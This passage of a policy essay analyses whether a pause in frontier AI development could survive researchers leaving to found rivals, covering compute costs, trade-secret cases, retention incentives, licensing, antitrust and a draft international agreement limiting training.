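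Meanwhile, the chips would get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year, after inflation. If a training run costs $1 billion today and this rate continues, the cost of the same run after *t* years is

$1 billion ÷ 1.49^*t*.

After five years, the cost is about $136 million. It would be $215 million at the low end of Epoch AI's 90% range (1.36) and $79 million at the high end (1.66). After ten years, the central estimate falls to about $19 million, which a moderately successful start-up could raise.

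These figures are rough. Epoch AI's rate is based on the purchase price of chips and the peak performance on their specification sheets, but a training run also needs electricity, buildings and staff. Progress has also been uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of chips took over. A general stop might slow progress by reducing demand for chips, though companies would still need them to run existing models.

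If algorithmic efficiency also kept improving 2.1-fold a year, the $1 billion run would cost only about $3.3 million after five years. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that efficiency would improve more slowly, because most past gains came with growing computing budgets, so the true cost would probably be well above $3.3 million.

Chips also get cheaper during a race, but a small company gains less from that because the leading models keep improving. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, and training costs grow 3.5-fold. After two more years of racing, the six could repeat today's $1 billion run for about $450 million, but the leading models would each use 25 times as much computing power and cost about $12 billion to train. After two years of a general stop, the same $450 million would train a model as good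 as the best in the world.

Developers can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so even after a general stop, outsiders would begin only months behind the laboratories. What the six know would give them a head start of about the same length over other outsiders. This small lead would last, because the people who might have closed it would have stopped. The six would not be the only ones with such a lead, since staff at every frontier developer would have similar knowledge.

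### Whether computing power is the real limit

What the six remember may not matter much if progress at the frontier comes mostly from using more chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much computing power, progress shared by the whole field, and each company's own methods contributed to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

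At the frontier, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best model at the end of the period used almost 5,000 times as much computing power as the best one at the start, while shared progress contributed only a factor of 7.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay ahead without better access to computing power.

Gundlach and colleagues add that some insights help less when a team has few chips. They trained small models of two designs, the LSTM and the Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. They estimate that all the improvements between 2012 and 2023 multiplied efficiency by about 3,400 at the computing budget of a typical notable model in 2023, but perhaps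 by only 20 for very small models. A lesson from a huge training run might therefore be nearly useless to six people with a small cluster.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their figures for large models from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has. They also left out reinforcement learning, which has become much more important since 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale. The two studies are not fully independent, because Neil Thompson worked on both.

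A larger problem is that all 809 models in Mertens and colleagues' data came from teams that already knew how to train a language model. Qualified pilots differ in speed mostly because of their aircraft, but an untrained person still can't fly one. The results show what separates the best working models from the others, but we can't use them to judge how far a team could get with plenty of chips and no experienced engineers.

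Knowledge also mattered much more below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Over the period, the least computing power any major developer needed to reach one fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. During a race, the six have to reach a target that keeps moving, and computing power matters most. After a general stop, the target would stay at the level where everyone halted, and efficient methods would matter more. However, the smaller models in the study were far from today's frontier, so the savings there might not be as large.

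The objection is strong at today's prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The $7 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by August would have covered about two months of that spending. But Anthropic spent only $433 million in all of 2023, when it was already competing with OpenAI, and Thinking Machines later raised more than four times as much in a single round. If frontier models had not advanced since 2023, several spin-offs could afford to match them.

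The cost of chips is therefore a much better barrier to a split after one laboratory stops than after a long general stop. Falling prices would erode this barrier over time, though deliberate limits on who can obtain computing power might preserve it.

### Whether leaked lessons could save 90% of the labour

Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that leaked ideas and lessons would let others build an uncontrollable AGI with 10% as much labour. Nobody has measured how much labour such lessons save. Computing power is an imperfect proxy for labour, but failed experiments use up both.

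To need only a tenth as much computing power as outsiders through better methods alone, the six would need a lead of about three years if methods improve 2.1-fold a year, a little over two years at 2.8-fold, and just over one year at eightfold. The measured lags are shorter than any of these. A ten-month lead would reduce the computing power needed to about 42% at 2.8-fold a year, and only to 18% even at eightfold.

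Yudkowsky's figure therefore looks too low for a competent rival, but it is more plausible for a newcomer. Mertens and colleagues found that major developers used computing power between 2.3 and 60.5 times as efficiently as small ones, a range that includes a factor of ten. The labour needed could also fall further than the computing power needed. If a laboratory spent equal effort on each of ten approaches and only one worked, someone who knew which one worked could skip nine-tenths of the search.

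The nuclear programmes give reason to doubt the guess, because the Soviet and British teams began with much of the knowledge they needed and still required far more people than they had planned. The guess also concerns AGI, which a laboratory that stops in time has not built. Its staff can therefore pass on only what they learned up to its last model.

### If AI does the research

Yudkowsky was counting human labour, and a new company may soon need much less of it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. Six founders could then direct thousands of agents, limited mainly by the computing power they could afford.

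Adding more AI assistants does not speed up progress proportionally. Even millions of virtual researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results, according to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. The quality of AI work is also a limit. Epoch AI tested six models in November 2026 on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its summary of the results. Somebody still has to choose the experiments and notice when a result is wrong, and senior researchers take that judgement with them when they leave. For now, AI probably lets a small breakaway group achieve more and makes each experienced founder more valuable.

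If AI systems acquire that judgement too, people who carry the knowledge out of a laboratory will matter less, because a well-funded outsider could rediscover its lessons without hiring anyone who had worked there. During a race, secrets would then lose their value even sooner. During a general stop, the effect would depend on whether such systems were already public. If people could download them, anyone with enough chips could restart the research, and keeping former employees from talking would do little to prevent it.

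If only the laboratories had models that could do their engineers' research, the weights of those models would become the most dangerous thing to take. A model stolen today lacks much of the skill of the engineers who built it, but someone who stole one of these models would get that skill too. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found while testing unreleased models may be an early example. Somebody with a copy of either model might be able to find them again without help from anyone who knew the method.

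## Legal and organisational ways to keep a stop intact

A laboratory can sue former employees who take its secrets, and the government can prosecute them. The best-known cases in self-driving cars and AI all involve copied files. The six researchers carry their knowledge in their heads, and trade-secret law is much less effective at stopping people from using what they remember. To keep them from restarting the work, the laboratory would have to give them reasons to stay, or governments would have to make rules that apply to new companies as well as existing ones.

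### What trade-secret law protects

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can sue anyone who acquires the secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or who discloses or uses it without permission. The Act does not prohibit discovering the same information independently.

In 2008 the Supreme Court of Ohio held that a client list could still be a trade secret when a former employee had only memorised it. In principle, then, the six could break the law by using what they remember, even if they took no files.

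In practice, the laboratory would struggle to prove it. Copying files usually leaves a record on a server, but an engineer could take a secret from memory without leaving one. The laboratory would have to show that the new company had used a particular secret, because engineers may use their general skill wherever they work. Under the Act, a court may also restrict someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misuse, "and not merely on the information the person knows". California's courts likewise refuse to assume that someone who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets.

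A laboratory that had stopped would also be an unusual plaintiff, because companies often sue over lost profits and it would have given those up voluntarily. It would mainly want an injunction, a court order forbidding the new company to use the secret.

### Three disputes over copied files

Anthony Levandowski was an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files, and the next month he left to found Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought in 2016. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. That May the judge ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, the laser sensors self-driving vehicles use to detect their surroundings, and Uber fired him. The companies settled during the trial in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information,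 but did not admit to having used it.

Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it. Like the six, Levandowski founded a company with people and knowledge from the old project, but Google had not stopped its work on self-driving cars.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. While still at Google, he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train such models. Prosecutors said its documents described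 plans to replicate Google's computing platform.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but upheld the trade-secret convictions.

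Each of those convictions carried up to ten years in prison. Ding received one year minus a day and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He was appealing his conviction at the time (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

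In the most recent dispute, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, who had helped train its chatbot Grok. It accused him of taking trade secrets in July 2025 after accepting a job at OpenAI. That September a judge temporarily barred Li from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reported. The suit and an FBI investigation were still going on in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

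xAI also sued OpenAI and lost twice. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, nearly all for OpenAI, and one had reportedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal account. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or used what the employees took. "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," she wrote, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

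xAI then argued that OpenAI had persuaded Li to reveal secrets while recruiting him. Lin replied that asking candidates about their previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process", in words that MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes. In June she dismissed the case for good, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported.

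| Employee | Start of the copying | First court action | Position at the latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski | December 2015 | Order restricting his work, 17 months later | Uber settled, and Trump pardoned him |
| Ding | May 2022 | Indictment, 22 months later | Sentenced to just under a year, and appealing |
| Li | July 2025, according to xAI | Order restricting his contact with OpenAI, about two months later | Suit against him open, suit against OpenAI dismissed |

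A secret training recipe keeps its value for roughly 6 to 18 months in a race, so a court that acted as slowly as the courts in the first two cases would usually be too late. A quick order like the one against Li could still help, but only if the laboratory noticed the copying at once.

Lin's rulings protect an employer that may not have known what its recruits had taken. The six would find it harder to use that defence, because what the founders knew would count as their company's knowledge. Founding a company could be legally riskier than joining a rival if any of them had copied files. Without copied files, the laboratory would have little evidence to bring to court.

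### Secrecy imposed by the state

Governments can protect information much more strictly than trade-secret law does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret by default. Under this "born secret" doctrine, even a private person's own discovery is secret from the moment it exists, and unauthorised disclosure can lead to prison. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. The government sued in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar law for AI would cover what the six remembered, but they could still use the knowledge themselves as long as they told nobody. American nuclear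 law deals with this by also forbidding private citizens to make atomic weapons, and a law on AI would have to restrict training models as well as sharing information about it.

### Giving people a reason to stay

A laboratory that can't prevent researchers from using what they know can try to make them want to stay. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* and the comments under it propose several ways to do this. No laboratory has yet tested these in a long stop.

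**Advance notice** is the easiest measure to adopt. The post suggests an internal prediction market in which employees would bet on whether a pause will happen, and the odds would show how likely they think it is. If a pause looked likely within a year, the laboratory would warn everyone. People who could not accept a pause might then leave before the most dangerous results existed. But the warning would also give dissenters a year to find investors and each other, and give anyone inclined to copy files time to do it. Researchers might also rush to finish their largest experiments before the pause began.

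**A planned "pause role"**, proposed by one commenter, would give each employee a project or team to join if the usual work halts. Managers would have to keep the plan up to date, and the commenter admits that the right projects would depend on what caused the pause. Another commenter is more hopeful, because software companies reorganise all the time and the people who run servers or clean data would hardly notice a change. Only the relatively small group of researchers would need new work, but they are also the people best able to found a rival.

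Another proposal is for a laboratory to increase its safety work gradually as the danger grows, to half of its resources or more, so that safety teams can absorb the remaining staff when a stop is called. The commenter who proposed this concedes that many safety methods also make models more capable. Staff reassigned to safety during a pause might therefore continue some of the halted research under another name.

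**Paid leave** would keep unhappy researchers on the payroll, for several years if necessary. California does not enforce non-compete clauses after employment ends, but employees owe their employer loyalty while it is paying them. A researcher on leave could plan a rival company but could not lawfully run one.

Paid leave would be inexpensive by the industry's standards. If 200 researchers each earned $1 million a year, 18 months of leave would cost $300 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every three days in the third quarter of 2026. If only one laboratory stopped, most of its secrets would have lost their value by the time the leave ended. In a general stop, secrets would keep their value much longer, so the leave would have to last as long as the stop.

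Researchers on paid leave can still resign. The leave would appeal most to people who were not going to found a company anyway, and the salary would matter little to the few who could raise a billion dollars. If the laboratory offered leave only to those few, it would encourage everyone else to threaten to resign.

**Pay that does not depend on progress** would keep staff from becoming cheaper to hire away when the share price falls. If the laboratory had promised an engineer $6 million in cash instead of shares, a rival would still have to beat the full amount after a stop. But young companies pay in shares partly because they lack cash, and good recruits want a share of the gains. If the laboratory might go bankrupt after a stop, it would also have to set the cash aside beforehand for the promise to be worth much.

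**Share buybacks** before a stop would do the same for shares that employees already own, leaving staff with less money that depends on continued progress. But if employees owned a tenth of a company worth $852 billion, as OpenAI was in 2026, the company would have to pay them about $85 billion. Other investors might also sue managers who had paid the full price while secretly planning a stop.

A buyback would reduce employees' opposition before a stop but might make it easier for them to leave afterwards, because they would have money to live on or invest in a new company. According to xAI's lawsuit, Li sold $7 million of xAI shares before he took the company's secrets.

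These measures can work without persuading everybody. In the earlier example of a 200-person laboratory, the chance that at least three people would leave was 32% when one dissenter in five was willing to resign. If better treatment reduced that share to one in ten, the chance would fall to 8%. Halving the share cuts the risk by three-quarters here because a new company needs several founders at once.

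But the calculation assumes that people decide separately, and friends may leave together. It also assumes that researchers care about money and interesting work, but those who believe a less careful rival is about to build AGI may regard paid leave as a bribe to do nothing.

One commenter doubts that retaining researchers would help for long. At most a few thousand people have ever been able to experiment on large clusters of chips, so their skills are scarce. If a paused laboratory pays its experts to stay idle, the commenter argues, tens of thousands of newcomers will learn the same skills elsewhere. Learning them would be much harder during a general stop, when nobody could practise on large training runs.

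### Limiting what each person knows

A laboratory can also prepare for departures by restricting each secret to the people who need it. Teams would see their own code and results but not other teams', and the laboratory would log who opened which files. If somebody left, it would cut off their access and know from the logs roughly what they had seen.

Suppose a training recipe has five parts and each researcher knows one. Six leavers picked at random would know 3.7 of the parts on average, and would have all five only 12% of the time. Most of that protection disappears if each researcher knows two parts, because six leavers would then have the whole recipe 77% of the time. Founders can also look for people who know the missing parts, including people at other laboratories, instead of picking each other at random.

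The restrictions only work if people follow them. Khan's colleagues at FDO ignored the limits on what he was allowed to see. Ding copied files for a year, and Google did not stop him. Restrictions worked better against a former xAI employee who, according to Courthouse News Service, tried and failed to open an internal document about data centres after moving to OpenAI.

Secrecy inside a laboratory slows research, because teams can't check each other's work and may repeat each other's mistakes. It could also make a split more likely, because if only one team saw the alarming test results, everyone else would have to take its word for the danger. It would be better for the laboratory to share the evidence for a stop widely and restrict access to the training methods, if it could separate the two.

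### Secrecy and the freedom to report danger

Separating them is difficult when employees talk to outsiders about safety, as a dispute at OpenAI illustrates. In early October 2026 the company fired two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that both researchers had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the research organisation OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

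OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies. It did not describe the violations publicly or link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In another statement, which Curi quotes, it said the employees had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe.

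The three published a joint letter on 8 October. They denied telling the news site The Information about concerns over whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. Korbak said the company had told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it.

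The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has named no specific violation, and the former employees are defending their reputations. But they also wrote in their letter that current staff had become afraid to speak. That fear would be a serious problem for a laboratory that had stopped, because colleagues would be the people most likely to notice if a manager quietly restarted a training run or a dissenter began copying code.

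The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets employees reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. But a dangerous training run may be legal, and the Act would not then protect an employee who reported it. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, goes further and protects certain safety staff who warn the authorities or their own managers of a catastrophic danger. Those protections don't extend to warnings made to a private auditor such as METR, so an employee who tells one too much may still have to rely on the company's goodwill.

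A laboratory could reduce this conflict by agreeing in writing on what an auditor may see and whom employees may tell about a danger. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised in September. Outside evaluators can examine a problem without anyone leaking it, but each of them is also another person who could leave with the secrets. Some conflict would remain, because explaining why a model is hard to monitor may require explaining how the laboratory trained it.

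### Rules that also bind new companies

All of these measures depend on the laboratory that stopped. A rule about training models would also apply to the company the six founded, even if they had never signed anything.

#### Licences and waiting periods

Under a licensing system, nobody could begin a large enough training run without government approval. The six would have to apply, and the regulator could ask why their old laboratory had stopped. In November 2026, Amodei made a related proposal that governments should be able to block the training or use of frontier models, even inside a company, if the models present an unacceptable risk.

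Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports this power but expects that disputes about when to use it will be unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. Such disputes would be especially hard to settle after a split, because the regulator would have to choose between 194 researchers who thought the next model too dangerous and six who had read the same test results and disagreed.

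A rule's criteria determine when it would first affect the six. Amodei would require "all frontier AI companies" to admit outside evaluators, but a spin-off might not count as one for a year or two. A rule based on the size of a training run would apply as soon as the spin-off planned a large run.

Amodei also proposes a 60- to 90-day wait before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland, whose group forecasts AI development, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company continued the practice. These delays are too short for a new company to catch up, since even Anthropic took about two years to do so.

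#### Limits on computing power

Lifland prefers to limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Such a cap would work well for new companies, because a regulator can count chips without judging how dangerous each model is. It would also limit how much computing power the six could use, which, unlike their knowledge, they can't take with them when they leave.

The cap would have to cover rented chips, or the six could avoid it by renting. It would also need to fall as training methods became more efficient, because a cap low enough to hold back a new company today might be too high in a few years.

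#### Agreements between companies

Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI had helped word the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The article compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other.

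American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to delay better products looks like one. In 1969 the Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled. AI companies would say they were slowing down to protect the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding because it thought low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that the society could not justify its ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

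Promising not to hire each other's dissenters after a stop would also be legally dangerous for the companies. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to employees who had sued over the companies' promises not to recruit each other's engineers.

Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law, or the government could impose the limits itself, which companies may lawfully ask it to do. An exemption alone would not solve the problem of the six, because a contract between existing companies can't bind one that doesn't exist yet. If the government imposed the limits on everyone, they would cover a new company, but established companies could use them to keep out competitors who posed no danger.

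### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted the most complete plan for binding newcomers. Under their proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, by limiting both chips and research.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
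| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s together (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the maximum. If the six bought 16 H100s, the most they could keep without monitoring, they would have to run them continuously for two years to reach 10^24 operations.

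Better training methods would gradually make these limits less effective, so the draft also restricts research. If the computation needed to train a model fell threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a model that requires 10^26 operations today would require about 4 × 10^23 after five years. The same 16 chips could then train it in about ten months. The restrictions cover research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train models outside monitored facilities, and the development of better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Narrow uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

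Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who, like the six, had worked on restricted topics, and could monitor where they worked. They could also place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people are involved. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred of them are critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget to build a frontier model.

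Scher and colleagues' plan combines punishment with help for AI researchers whom the agreement puts out of work. As a precedent, they cite the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in 1994 and found peaceful jobs for Soviet weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills. An international fund could support researchers as paid leave does at one laboratory, without depending on the survival of a company that has given up its main business.

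The draft also protects people who report violations. It voids any contract that would prevent them from reporting and requires governments to offer them and their families asylum. If one of the six had doubts about the new company, that person could report it without fear of a lawsuit.

### Liberty, power and enforcement

The objection about liberty is serious, because the agreement would restrict people who had broken no law. Researchers could spend decades answering questions about their jobs because of work that was legal when they did it. They could not freely teach or publish what they knew, and in the United States such a ban might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue it is necessary here because the alternative is worse. If methods kept improving, ordinary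 home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those as well.

That argument is only as strong as the case that AGI is dangerous. Monitoring a few thousand well-paid specialists is a small burden if the stop prevents human extinction, but if the alarm was false, governments would have punished the people who were right. A time limit, independent courts and compensation would make the burden fairer but would not remove it.

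The agreement would also give a few governments enormous power. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its ruling council, and each would have a veto over the technical body that runs the system. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a persuasive argument against letting the race continue, but it doesn't show that the power would be safest with two governments.

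Governments might use the same powers to keep the race going. A commenter under *Employee Incentives* expects that, as AI becomes militarily important, governments will nationalise the laboratories and forbid researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else. That would prevent the six from founding a company. But the commenter also expects those governments to refuse to pause, in which case the work would continue and the six would have no need to leave.

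Enforcement is difficult even if everyone accepts the aims. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The six could move to a country outside the agreement. The coalition would then have to rely on export controls and sanctions or, as a last resort, on disrupting the project.

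The draft also has a weak procedure for suspected cheating. A short-notice inspection requires the whole council's consent, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would then depend on its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues expect those services to notice a large project with many chips, but a few researchers developing a new method on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The six could work that way until they needed a large cluster.
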